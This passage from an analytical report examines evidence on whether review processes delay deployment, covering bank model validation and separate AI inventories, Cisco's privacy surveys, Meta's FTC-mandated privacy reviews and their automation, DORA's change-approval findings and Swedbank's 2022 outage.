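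Other steps besides validation also slowed AI deployment at these firms. Some participants pointed to mandatory privacy assessments, others to contract talks with AI suppliers that did not know the rules banks must follow. The suppliers' unfamiliarity with these rules offers some support for the earlier idea that a seller with its documents ready could get through a buyer's checks faster.

### Systems that never reach the validators

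A bank can also deploy a system faster by deciding that it is not a model. ProSight's survey suggests that many institutions now keep AI out of their ordinary model reviews. In 2026, 59% of respondents' institutions recorded AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14% a year earlier. The share that gave a separate committee responsibility for AI policy rose from 4% to 28%.

How much checking a system gets depends heavily on its label:

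| How the institution classifies the AI system | Share of respondents whose institutions validate such systems at least sometimes |
|---|---|
| As a model | 87% |
| In a separate AI inventory | 58% |
| As a tool that is not a model | 40% |

The other 42% of respondents in the middle row never validate the systems in their separate inventory. Another 38% do so only sometimes.

ProSight did not state how many institutions responded, and the jump from 14% to 59% in one year is large enough that a change in who answered may explain some of it. The labels may also reflect real differences in risk, because a tool that helps staff summarise meetings needs less testing than a model that approves mortgages. Some of the unvalidated systems may not be in real use either, since only 29% of respondents said their institutions had any AI system in continuous, well-governed operation.

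Still, the separate route often involves little checking. Among ProSight's respondents, 44% did not monitor or test individual uses of AI, and another 31% did so only ad hoc. The most common control, which 71% used, was to have a person review the AI's output. A person who approves hundreds of AI answers a day can easily stop reading them closely, yet Risk.net's study found that few banks formally evaluate whether such review works. It also found that a third keep no logs for generative AI models.

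The survey doesn't show that banks set up separate inventories to avoid review. A bank might do it because its validators lack methods for testing language models, or because it wants specialists to handle them. The motive doesn't change the effect on a low-scrutiny system. SR 26-2 made the separation official for generative and agentic AI months after many institutions had adopted it.

Reclassification can also make a bank's review process look faster than it is. In an invented example, a bank validates 100 systems a year. Forty of them use generative AI and take 9 months each, and the other 60 take 3 months, so the average is 5.4 months. The bank then moves 30 of the AI systems to a separate list and stops validating them. The average for the remaining 70 falls to about 3.9 months, although no validation has become faster. The 30 systems reach users months earlier only because nobody independent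 has tested them, so neither result is evidence of efficient governance.

Outside suppliers can also escape effective challenge. In ProSight's survey, 88% of respondents' institutions outsourced some of their model work, but only 2% of respondents thought that suppliers explained the hidden parts of their models very or extremely well. Yet 96% had not ended any supplier relationship over model risk in the past three years. When a supplier fell short, institutions more often recorded a finding (54%), reconsidered the model's risk rating (49%) or monitored the model more closely (44%).

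Ending a contract is an extreme step, so the low number of terminations could mean that suppliers fix problems when banks complain. The poor marks for explanation make that less likely. Will Kutteh, who directs the ProSight group that ran the survey, says banks are "beholden to their providers" because building their own models can cost too much. The Consumer Bankers Association also describes smaller banks that cannot get information out of large AI companies. Validators may have more influence before the bank signs, since 76% of respondents said that model risk staff take part in bringing in new suppliers. The survey did not count suppliers turned away at that stage. After a system is in place, a reviewer who cannot realistically remove it has little of the standing that effective challenge requires.

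In September 2026 the regulators proposed new guidance on banks' relationships with suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). The guidance could change how much information banks request from their suppliers, but more documents will not help a bank that has no alternative supplier.

### Where a causal answer could come from

Credit unions seem a natural comparison for banks because they also lend money and take deposits, but their regulator never issued guidance as full as SR 11-7. GAO found the regulator's model risk guidance limited in scope and detail and recommended that it cover more kinds of models. In March 2026 the regulator pointed to a new web page of AI resources, but GAO kept the recommendation open because the page lacked the detailed guidance it had asked for.

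A simple comparison of credit unions and banks would not show whether validation rules make banks slower to adopt models, because the two groups differ in other ways. Most credit unions are far smaller than the banks for which SR 11-7 mattered most. They have fewer specialists and buy more of their technology from suppliers, so they could be slower to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to review. They could also be faster in some areas, since installing a supplier's product takes less time than building a model.

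Comparing credit unions with banks of the same size would remove part of the problem, but it would still be unclear what the comparison tested. Limited guidance may mean less review, which should save time, but it may also leave a credit union unsure what its examiner expects, which could cause delays. These effects could both be large and cancel out, producing a finding of no difference. Small banks have also had looser expectations since 2025, when the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year.

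The staggered adoption of SR 11-7 offers a better comparison. The Federal Reserve and the OCC adopted the guidance in 2011, but the FDIC did so only in June 2017. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises those that have not. For six years, the guidance formally applied to some state-chartered banks but not to others of similar size. A researcher could compare how quickly the two groups introduced automated credit models before 2011, between 2011 and 2017, and after 2017. If SR 11-7 slowed banks down, those supervised by the Federal Reserve should have fallen behind after 2011, and the gap should have narrowed after 2017.

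This test has weaknesses too. FDIC examiners may have asked for much the same things before 2017, and banks choose whether to join the Federal Reserve System. The larger obstacle is that banks do not publish the dates on which they proposed and launched each model. Their regulators could obtain many of those dates, since banks' model inventories commonly list models under development as well as those in use.

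The $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2 is of limited use for studying how model validation affects deployment. Banks just above and just below it are similar enough to compare, but the agencies have promised not to criticise either group for ignoring the guidance. For both groups, the guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems banks most want to deploy.

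## Privacy review and privacy by design

People who claim that review speeds up business often cite a survey by Cisco (2018), which sells networking and security products. Cisco found that customers' privacy concerns delayed sales by an average of 16.8 weeks at companies with the least developed privacy practices and 3.4 weeks at those with the most developed. Unlike the bank surveys, this one compares companies with stronger and weaker practices and gives the difference in weeks. But it measures how long customers delay buying, not how long companies take to launch a product.

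### From seven principles to a legal duty

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed privacy by design in the 1990s and later set it out in seven principles. Under these principles, companies should prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them, make privacy the default setting, and build it into a system from the start. They should also protect data until they delete it, let others verify their practices, and put users' interests first. The remaining principle, which Cavoukian calls "positive-sum", is that a company can have both privacy and full functionality.

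Suppose a map app estimates traffic from the speed of its users' phones. If engineers strip out identities before storing the data, the traffic map can work just as well, and the company never holds a record of where each person went. This fits Cavoukian's principle, but working out how to do it might take the engineers an extra month. A product can therefore keep all its functions and still launch later.

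The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, turned part of this idea into law. Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into their plans and operations and, by default, to use only the personal data necessary for each purpose. It lets them consider both the cost of a safeguard and the risk to people, so legislators accepted that privacy can involve a trade-off.

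Unlike Article 25, Article 35 of the GDPR requires a review. An organisation must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Such processing includes large-scale use of health records and automated decisions that seriously affect people. UK law has the same requirement.

A retailer that wants software to rank job applicants, for instance, would describe what data the software uses and why. It would then judge whether it needs all of that data, identify the risks to applicants, and list measures to reduce them. The assessors might find that the software doesn't need home addresses, which a programmer could remove in an afternoon. They might also find that it ranks people lower for having taken time off to raise children, which could take months to fix.

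The GDPR sets no deadline for finishing a DPIA, and one assessment can cover several similar projects. If an organisation cannot reduce a remaining high risk, it must consult the privacy regulator before starting the project. The regulator has 8 weeks to respond, or up to 14 for a complex case, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. This possible delay gives organisations a strong reason to solve the problem themselves. Low-risk projects need no DPIA, so the process is a form of tiered review.

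### What Cisco measured

For the 2018 edition of its study, Cisco surveyed more than 3,600 security professionals in 25 countries. It asked the nearly 3,000 who knew their organisation's privacy processes whether customers' privacy concerns added time to the sales cycle, and about 65% said yes. These respondents also rated their organisation's privacy maturity on a five-level scale, from informal, incomplete procedures to procedures that are continually improved through regular review and feedback.

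| Self-rated privacy maturity | Respondents | Average sales delay in weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 580 | 16.8 |
| Repeatable | 551 | 9.8 |
| Defined | 619 | 5.1 |
| Managed | 645 | 4.4 |
| Optimized | 591 | 3.4 |

The sales delay excludes everything that happens before a product goes on sale, so a company that held a product back for a year of internal privacy review could still report a delay of 3.4 weeks. The maturity scale also covers much more than review. It has 73 elements, according to a Cisco blog post, including an inventory of all the personal data the company holds. If a customer asked what a product stores, staff at an optimized company could look it up in the inventory, while staff at an ad hoc company might have to investigate because their inventory may be out of date.

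The same person reported both the maturity level and the delay. Respondents were security staff, who may have known less about sales than sales staff did. Someone proud of the privacy programme might rate it highly and also play down the delays it causes or fails to prevent. However, Cisco ran the survey double-blind, so respondents had no particular reason to please the company.

A few very long delays could also have raised the averages substantially. Cisco says a significant number of organisations reported delays of 50 to 100 weeks, but it published no medians. If 58 of the 580 ad hoc organisations had each reported a 75-week delay, those answers alone would account for 7.5 weeks of the group's 16.8-week average.

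Customers' expectations differ too. Average delays ranged from 2.8 weeks in China to 15.4 weeks in Latin America outside Mexico, a spread almost as wide as the one between maturity levels. Suppliers in government and healthcare reported the longest delays by industry. Cisco did not compare mature and immature companies within the same country or industry, so those factors could explain some of the difference between maturity levels.

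In the same survey, organisations that centralised their privacy staff reported an average delay of 9.8 weeks, compared with 7.1 for those that spread them across departments and 4.6 for those that did some of each. This is a problem for advocates of formal review, because a company that sends every project through one privacy office would probably call itself centralised. Centralised companies may have longer delays because their customers are more demanding, but people interpreting the maturity figures usually ignore that kind of explanation too.

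### How a gap of 13 weeks became two

Cisco's *Maximizing the value of your data privacy investments* (2019) grouped companies by how ready they said they were for the GDPR. Those that said they met all or most of its requirements reported an average delay of 3.4 weeks. The average was 4.5 weeks for those that expected to be ready within a year and 5.4 weeks for the rest. Cisco's *From Privacy to Profit* (2020) instead grouped organisations by how respondents scored them on seven elements of privacy management, such as training and risk assessment.

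| Edition | Grouping | Delay at the most prepared (weeks) | Delay at the least prepared (weeks) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Privacy maturity | 3.4 | 16.8 | 13.4 |
| 2019 | GDPR readiness | 3.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 2020 | Score on seven elements | 3.6 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

The delay at the best-prepared companies hardly changed, while the delay at the least prepared fell by more than 11 weeks in one year. The broader groups used in 2019 explain some of this, since 59% of respondents that year put their company in the top group. But combining the top three levels from 2018, which hold 62% of respondents, gives an average delay of about 4.3 weeks, which is still about 9 weeks shorter than the 13.4-week average for the bottom two levels.

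Cisco also changed what it reported. The 2019 comparison covers only sales to existing customers, which were delayed by an average of 3.9 weeks. Sales to new prospects were delayed by 4.7 weeks, and Cisco did not break that figure down by readiness. Being ready for one law may also be a weaker sign of good practice than maturity is. The answers may be unstable too, since the average delay in Mexico dropped from 13.0 weeks to 2.9 between the two editions, and it is hard to think of anything Mexican companies could have done in a year to cause that.

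Cisco (2019) announced in a press release that sales delays had become 50% shorter. The 50% comes from comparing the new figure for existing customers with the 2018 average of 7.8 weeks, which did not separate existing from prospective customers. Using the new figure for prospective customers, the fall is 40%. Over the same period, the share of companies reporting any delay rose from about two-thirds to 87%, before dropping to 62% the following year.

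Two weeks is a more credible estimate of the gap than 13, because it appeared in two editions that used different groupings. It may still overstate the effect of privacy work. GDPR-ready companies were also less likely to have had a data breach in the past year (74%, against 89% of the least ready), and their systems were down for fewer hours when one occurred. Good privacy practice could explain all of these advantages, but so could good management in general.

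### The latest edition has no weeks

Cisco stopped publishing the length of sales delays in weeks with its 2021 edition. The most recent edition, *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026), draws on a September 2025 survey of more than 5,200 professionals. In it, 95% of organisations say their privacy investments have reduced sales delays or friction. Only 37% named that benefit in 2019, but that year's respondents picked from a list, which may have made them more selective.

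The 95% figure is too general to be very useful. Cisco listed six possible benefits, from fewer losses in data breaches to greater appeal to investors, and between 94% and 96% of organisations reported each one. Such uniform agreement suggests that respondents were expressing general approval of privacy programmes. Only 49% said they measured the programme's effect on sales, such as shorter deal delays, so many of the others were probably reporting an impression.

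Cisco has made stronger claims over time while giving less specific figures. In the 2026 edition, Jen Yokoyama, a senior lawyer at the company, says that strong governance "doesn't slow innovation — it accelerates it". Cisco also says that organisations with strong privacy and governance frameworks report faster AI deployment, but it gives no deployment times and does not compare strong frameworks with weak ones.

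### When a seller's answers replace a buyer's questions

The surveys are more useful for understanding how internal review could shorten a sale. In 2019 Cisco asked what caused the delays. The most common answer, from 49% of respondents, was that the seller had to investigate a customer's specific or unusual requirements. Respondents also cited translating privacy information into the customer's language (42%) and finding the right person to answer questions (28%). A company that reviews and documents its product can do much of this work before a customer asks about privacy.

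Privacy by design would matter most for the 38% who said they had to redesign the product to meet a customer's requirements. These sellers do the design work either way, and doing it early spares the customer the wait. But 33% said they could not or would not meet the requirements. If a product makes money from data that customers don't want to share, a review will only help the seller discover the disagreement sooner.

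An internal privacy review can delay a product's first sale even if it shortens the sales process for each customer. In a hypothetical case, the review takes 6 weeks and cuts each customer's own privacy checks from 5 weeks to 3. A customer waiting at the original launch date gets the product 9 weeks after that date, instead of 5. A customer who first asks about it a year later gets it 2 weeks sooner than without the review. The company could accurately say that the review delayed its first deployment or that it sped up later adoption.

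An outside auditor can certify a seller's privacy practices once against a standard such as ISO 27701, and every buyer can then rely on the result. Cisco's *Forged by the Pandemic* (2021) says that a certificate can save time in contract negotiations, though it does not estimate how much. The share of organisations that consider certificates when choosing a supplier or product rose from 82% in 2020 to 90% in 2021, and 96% called them important in 2026.

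Those percentages show that buyers want certificates, but not that buyers skip their own checks as a result. In the 2026 edition, 73% of organisations said they verify and monitor whether outside AI tools follow new regulations and principles such as privacy and fairness. A buyer may use certificates to decide which suppliers to consider and then examine those suppliers as closely as before, in which case a certificate helps the seller win the contract but doesn't speed up the process.

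### Projects that privacy law slows or stops

Companies that have to write data protection impact assessments report that these slow deployment, while Cisco's surveys suggest the opposite. But Cisco's figures don't include time to deployment, which is what financial firms complained about at the Bank of England's meetings.

Many countries require companies to store certain data locally. In Cisco's 2026 survey, 67% of companies that operate globally said such requirements had slowed their deployments, as did 56% of companies in a single market. These rules can require a company to build or rent a second data centre, and they would cause delay even if its own privacy reviewers approved every project the same day.

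The largest estimates of lost products concern the GDPR as a whole. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The paper found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. It estimated, using a model of the app market, that the law would eventually reduce both app use and consumers' benefit from apps by about a third. That estimate does not include what people gain from better privacy.

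Because the law took effect across the European Union at the same time, the study relies heavily on changes over time, and other changes in the store around May 2018 could have affected the result. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, used American companies as a comparison group and found that investment in young European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that the GDPR discouraged some new products.

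Neither result measures the effect of an internal privacy review on a company's projects. Developers could have withdrawn apps without ever writing a DPIA, because they feared a fine, had no lawful reason to collect the data they were selling, or didn't think a game with 200 users was worth updating. A company that already follows the GDPR should not expect to lose half of its new products by adding its own review.

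The app study, however, reveals a gap in Cisco's evidence. Cisco surveyed organisations that were still in business and had customers, so developers who gave up when the law took effect could not report a sales delay. Such a survey could show privacy helping the companies that remain but miss the products that were never released.

### Facebook has to review every product

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, adopted its product review under legal pressure. In 2012 it settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In July 2019 the government accused it of breaking that settlement by misleading users about their privacy controls and failing to run an adequate privacy programme. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept much stricter terms.

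The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks, the safeguards, and whether users receive enough notice and, where necessary, give consent. Facebook must then record whether it approved the project, approved it with conditions or rejected it. The requirement also covers WhatsApp and Instagram, according to the FTC's announcement.

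The order also requires the company to write a fuller statement for any project that poses a material risk, for example because it is aimed at children or uses health data. The statement must list any known safeguards the company decided not to use and explain why. The chief executive and an outside assessor receive a report on the reviews every quarter, and the assessor evaluates the whole privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The order sets no time limit for a review and does not require a person to conduct it.

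Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that he expected new products to take longer to build under the new process. In the same post, he wrote that the work would take "hundreds of engineers and more than a thousand people", according to SiliconANGLE (2019). The finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that privacy and compliance would need significant investment in process, people and infrastructure (Rappler, 2019).

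Zuckerberg's forecast deserves some weight because it was bad news for a company that prized speed. He had a motive to emphasise the burden, since he wanted the public to believe that Facebook was taking the settlement seriously. But he also knew how his engineers worked and what the order would require of them, and he was comparing the new process with the company's existing one.

In *FTC Agreement Brings Rigorous New Standards for Protecting Your Privacy* (2019), Facebook disclosed that, while responding to the investigation, it had found flaws in its systems that still gave some partners access to data. It found no abuse. The company also planned a wider review of its systems, which it expected to uncover more problems.

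Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports that the company has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. Most of that money cannot be attributed to review alone, because the programme also includes new software to control how engineers use data. More than 3,000 employees work mainly on privacy, and the company reviews an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month before they launch. Twice a year, product teams spend an average of 6 to 8 weeks on privacy planning. Meta does not specify how much other work they do in those weeks, so the planning could involve a series of meetings or seriously disrupt their work for three to four months a year.

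Meta credits standard decision criteria and the reuse of earlier reviews for its ability to handle so many projects. Staff who disagree about a risk can take the dispute to senior managers and eventually to the chief executive. These practices make the review process clearer and probably faster. Meta has not published how long its reviews take, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zuckerberg's forecast came true.

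### Instant decisions

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had to approve an update before it reached billions of users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself verifies that it has met those requirements before launch. Human review is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk.

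Meta disputed parts of this account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said people write the rules in advance and software applies them, for instance by giving a new product a standard set of requirements for deleting data. He said human reviewers handle anything the rules don't cover. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, and said AI would help speed up the process.

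Sherman's account of who writes the rules is reassuring, but the software can apply them only to what the product team discloses. A team that doesn't realise its feature could expose teenagers' locations will not mention that risk in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

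Meta says publicly that privacy is a core part of how it evaluates engineering teams. NPR reports that it also evaluates product teams on how quickly they launch. Both can be true, but a team under pressure to ship will find it easier to show that it launched quickly than that it thought hard about privacy.

Other former employees disagreed about the change. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, said automation could reduce duplicated work, as long as people check the system. Krieger also saw room to streamline reviews but thought too much automation would make them worse. A former executive said that launching more products with less scrutiny "means you're creating higher risks". Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. But the documents NPR saw showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety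 and risks to young people.

If Meta automated 90% of its 1,400 monthly privacy reviews, 1,260 projects a month would get an immediate answer and 140 would still go to a person. This could save a lot of review time, but it could also lead to many mistakes. If, in just 1% of automated reviews (a hypothetical rate), the software missed a serious problem that a person would have caught, about 150 projects with such problems would launch each year. Audits after launch would find some of them, but only after people had started using the product.

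Projects that still need a human reviewer would not necessarily get a faster answer. Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk teams in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). In a memo quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, its privacy chief, Michel Protti, explained that "we don't need as many roles in some areas".

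Such cuts can be risky, as the queue formula shows. Suppose a department can review 1,500 projects a month and receives 1,400. If we treat it as one very fast reviewer, a project takes about 7 hours on average. If the company cuts both figures by nine-tenths, to 150 and 140, the average rises to about 3 days. The department is busy for the same share of the time, but its spare capacity falls from 100 projects a month to 10. The remaining projects would also be the hardest, so the real wait could be longer.

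In Meta's latest account, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026) writes that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could begin. AI now fills in much of the paperwork and scans product plans and code for possible problems while engineers are still writing them. In most cases it does "a first pass", and experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact projects. Meta has also extended the process beyond privacy to safety and security, and conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year.

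This change plausibly shortens preparation, even if the final decision takes as long as before. Protti says the results are "clear" and that reviews are faster and more accurate, but gives no times or error rates. Even good figures would only show how automated review compares with human review, not how it compares with having no review.

One of the former employees who spoke to NPR doubted that faster reviews would help Meta launch products successfully. This person said each new product attracts so much outside scrutiny that launching with less preparation "almost seems self-defeating". Meta's audits of automated decisions should show how often the software misses a serious problem, but the company has not published the results.

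## Approval of software changes

Many companies require someone to approve every change to the software their customers use, even a one-line change. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, found that 23 financial firms made an average of 35,000 such changes each in 2019. At that volume, even a short approval step can add up to a lot of time.

DORA, a research programme that Google bought in 2018, has surveyed software staff about how their teams approve changes. It found that teams needing approval from outside the team deliver software more slowly, and it found no evidence that they have fewer failures. Unlike the bank and privacy surveys, it measured how clear the approval process was separately from how heavy it was.

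### From an edit to live software

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants the checkout page to accept a new kind of card. She edits the code and commits it, which records the new version in a system her team shares. Automated tests place trial orders and check the totals, and a colleague reads the edit and may ask for corrections. Someone then deploys the change by installing it on the computers that serve customers.

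Companies differ in whose approval an engineer needs before deploying a software change. The strictest common process requires the engineer to send a request to a senior manager or to a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team. Some companies send only high-risk changes to the board, a form of tiered review. Others rely on a colleague's review or automated tests, or let engineers deploy without approval.

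Some rules, including those for payment cards, require someone other than the author to approve each software change. DORA recommends that a colleague give this approval, so a company that follows its advice stops using an approval board but still requires a review.

### What DORA measures

DORA scores teams on four measures. The table gives the median answers of the best and worst groups in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019).

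| Measure | Meaning | "Elite" group | "Low" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Time from committing code to running it live | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases changes | Several times a day | Between monthly and every six months |
| Restore time | Time to repair a fault that affects users | Less than an hour | One week to one month |
| Change failure rate | Share of changes that harm the service and need a repair | 0–15% | 46–60% |

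Lead time is much shorter than time to deployment because it leaves out everything before the commit, including the decision to pursue a project and most of the programming. When the FCA asked firms' board members how long it took to approve, build and deploy an innovative idea that needed IT changes, most said 6 to 12 months. If a change advisory board adds one week to a nine-month project, abolishing the board saves less than 3% of the total time, although the same week would make up most of the lead time for a small repair.

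### A heavy process and a clear one

*Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017. It reports that teams that needed outside approval had longer lead times, deployed less often and took longer to restore service, while their failure rates were no different. It calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

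In its 2019 study, DORA asked about weight and clarity separately. It called a process heavyweight if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an outside body such as a board. It called a process clear if team members knew every step from "submitted" to "accepted" and felt confident of getting through in a timely manner. A process can be both, for example if changes go to a board that meets every Tuesday and publishes its exact requirements.

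DORA had no list of software staff to sample from, so it advertised the survey through email lists and social media and asked people to pass it on. Almost 1,000 people responded. DORA then grouped them by similarity on the four measures using Ward's method, which starts with each person as a separate group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The elite group had 20% of respondents, the high group 23%, the medium group 44% and the low group 12%.

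Respondents with a heavyweight process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low (slowest) group, and those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the elite group. If half of all respondents had a heavyweight process, the first ratio would put about 17% of them in the low group, compared with 7% of other respondents, so most respondents with a heavyweight process would still be outside the low group.

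The result on clarity is close to what companies mean when they say a clear process makes them faster. It also agrees with Stern's finding that the FDA reviewed devices faster after it published guidance. But DORA's definition of clarity includes confidence in a timely decision. Staff who get approvals back the same day will feel confident even if the rules were explained badly, so the ratio of 1.8 probably reflects speed as well as clarity. The link between change approvals and delivery performance was also significant only at the 5% level, while most other links in the study reached the 0.1% level.

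DORA's 2019 summary of its earlier findings on failures is confusing. It states that heavyweight approvals were "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which means that teams with such approvals had fewer failures. DORA may have meant that these teams did worse on this measure, since *Accelerate* uses "negatively correlated with lead time" to mean slower. Neither reading matches the finding in *Accelerate* of no correlation. In the next paragraph, DORA cites the same research and says it found no evidence that formal approval lowers the failure rate, which is probably the safest version of the result.

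### Why approvals can lead to larger releases

DORA's explanation for why approval boards might not reduce failures is that they increase batch size, the number of changes in one release. Team Topologies quotes Gus Paul, an executive at Morgan Stanley, on an engineer there who recorded what it took to release one line of code. Creating the paperwork and getting it approved took 81 steps. If the paperwork is much the same for one line as for a thousand, programmers will save up their changes and submit them together, which makes releases less frequent and larger, and larger releases are riskier. DORA reports that its 2019 data supported this argument.

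In an invented example, a team writes 20 changes a month, and each has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If the team releases them one at a time, 1% of its releases fail. If it releases all 20 together, the chance that at least one is faulty is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The team produces about one fault every five months whether it releases changes singly or 20 at a time. Much of the increase in the failure rate therefore occurs simply because each release contains more changes. Larger releases do extra harm when the team has to repair a fault, because it must search through 20 changes instead of checking one. If it withdraws the whole release, customers also lose 19 good changes. Changes can also interfere with each other, and 20 changes make 190 possible pairs. If changes are ready at random times, each also waits an average of two weeks for a monthly release.

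*Accelerate* reports no correlation between approval boards and failure rates, but the boards may still prevent some faults. If teams with boards release larger batches of changes, their failure rate should be higher for that reason alone, so a similar rate could mean that the boards are offsetting the effect of batch size.

### Do boards cause the delay?

Waiting a week for an approval board adds a week to a team's lead time, unless the board saves the team time elsewhere. That part of the result needs little statistical proof. It is much less certain that boards explain the whole gap between fast and slow teams, or that abolishing them would make software more reliable.

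DORA surveyed each person once, so it could not tell whether the approval board or the release problems came first. It also says that organisations often respond to release problems by adding heavier approvals. This would produce reverse causation, with boards most common at companies whose software was already failing. Old software could also both cause more failures and lead a company to set up a board. DORA's model did control for industry and for whether a company had more than 5,000 employees. These larger companies performed worse than smaller ones.

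The respondents reported their own performance, and DORA recruited mainly people familiar with DevOps, an approach in which programmers and the staff who run live systems work closely together and release small changes often. Supporters of DevOps tend to dislike approval boards, which may have biased their answers. Toby Weston, an engineer who helped run the DORA survey at Deutsche Bank, warns that less experienced teams may overestimate their abilities, while more experienced ones may judge themselves more harshly.

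The *2020 State of DevOps Report* (Puppet and CircleCI, 2020), a separate survey of more than 2,400 people, reported high inefficiency at 83% of firms with many formal approvals and 9% of firms with few. This is limited evidence that boards are inefficient, because Puppet and CircleCI, which both sell tools for automating software work, counted a process as efficient partly if it needed only one approval and had a mandatory wait of less than two weeks. A company with a committee and several levels of management sign-off would score badly by definition.

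Their comparison of four types of company is more informative:

| Formal approvals | Automated testing and deployment | Share with highly effective change management |
|---|---|---|
| Few | High | 32% |
| Few | Low | 20% |
| Many | Low | 11% |
| Many | High | 3% |

Companies with few approvals and little automation did better than those with many approvals. However, many of them were small, and programmers in a small company can often settle a question in person. Staff at companies with both many approvals and high automation were the most confident that their process reduced risk and downtime, although those companies had the worst effectiveness scores. These staff also reported that people often approved changes without proper consideration or bypassed the process altogether.

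The FCA had better data on failures because it used firms' own records of more than a million changes. It found that 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes, which usually went to a board. Firms send boards the most complicated changes, so the higher rate doesn't show that boards cause failures. But boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Staff may prepare more carefully when they know someone will check, as with ethics boards, but the FCA questioned how effective the boards were.

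Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures, as the batch-size argument predicts, and so did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year. Firms that relied more on DevOps had slightly more failures, though the FCA considered its sample too small to draw a conclusion. Only 1.5% of emergency changes, which went through a shortened review, caused new incidents. That figure may be too low, because staff could have recorded a failed repair under the incident that was already open. Overall, the FCA's evidence supports small releases more strongly than it supports abolishing oversight.

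### The change that Swedbank did not review

On 28 April 2022, staff at Swedbank, Sweden's largest bank by number of customers, made an error in the settings while changing one of its most critical systems to handle new EU sanctions on Russia. *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), the decision on the case by the Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen, reports that the error stopped about 1.7 million deposit transactions and that almost 960,000 customers saw incorrect balances. About 160,000 customers could not make payments.

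The bank's rules required its change advisory board to approve the change because staff were making it outside the usual hours for such work, but nobody asked the board. Staff also skipped the risk assessment and the recovery plan, and they did not tell the system's supplier, which had earlier expressed uncertainty about the change. The bank still had four weeks before it had to send the regulator the information required under the sanctions.

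Balances were correct again by the morning of 30 April, but the repair delayed 2.1 million payments and credited some cash deposits twice. Some customers spent the extra money and ended up with negative balances when the bank corrected the mistake. The bank resolved the last technical errors on 4 May and declared the crisis fully managed a week later. The regulator fined it 850 million kronor, about $82 million according to Reuters' *Swedbank receives $82 mln administrative fine over lack of IT control* (2023).

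Swedbank acknowledged that skipping the approval process had probably slowed its analysis of the fault and made the damage worse. The approval board might still have missed the wrong setting, since many boards approve nearly everything. Even then, a recovery plan would probably have helped, because much of the trouble came from the repair. A check that might have taken a few days could have saved the bank a good part of two weeks.

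High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* draws the opposite lesson. The written procedure did not stop anyone, and the regulator fined the bank because none of its controls caught the omission. But the staff never used the board, so the case doesn't show how well the board reviews the changes it receives. After the outage, Swedbank began building a function into the system to make staff follow the process.

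### When a team can undo a mistake

A team can often fix faulty software by restoring the previous version. It can also limit the damage with a canary release, which sends the new version to perhaps a tenth of users first. If harm is proportional to the number of users affected and the time, a fault that reaches everyone for a full day does 240 times as much harm as one the team removes from a canary release after an hour. To protect users equally well through prevention alone, an approval board would have to catch all but one in 240 faults.

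This advantage disappears when a change's effects persist after the code is rolled back. Swedbank could correct its balances in less than two days, but it could not undo what customers had already spent. Restoring old code doesn't retrieve leaked medical records either. The case for light review therefore depends more on how easily a company can undo a change's effects than on the size of the change, since a single line of code can alter a button's colour or cause a thousand invoices to be paid twice.

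DORA recommends that companies flag high-risk changes early and examine them more closely, while a colleague and automated tests check the rest. In his talk *Automated Change Management* (2022), Gus Paul of Morgan Stanley describes software that assesses a change's risk from data on how programmers developed it and can approve the change automatically. According to the talk's summary, the method speeds up delivery and lowers risk. Such software can use test results and other records, whereas Meta's automated privacy review depends heavily on what a product team writes in a questionnaire.

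### Review when AI writes much of the code

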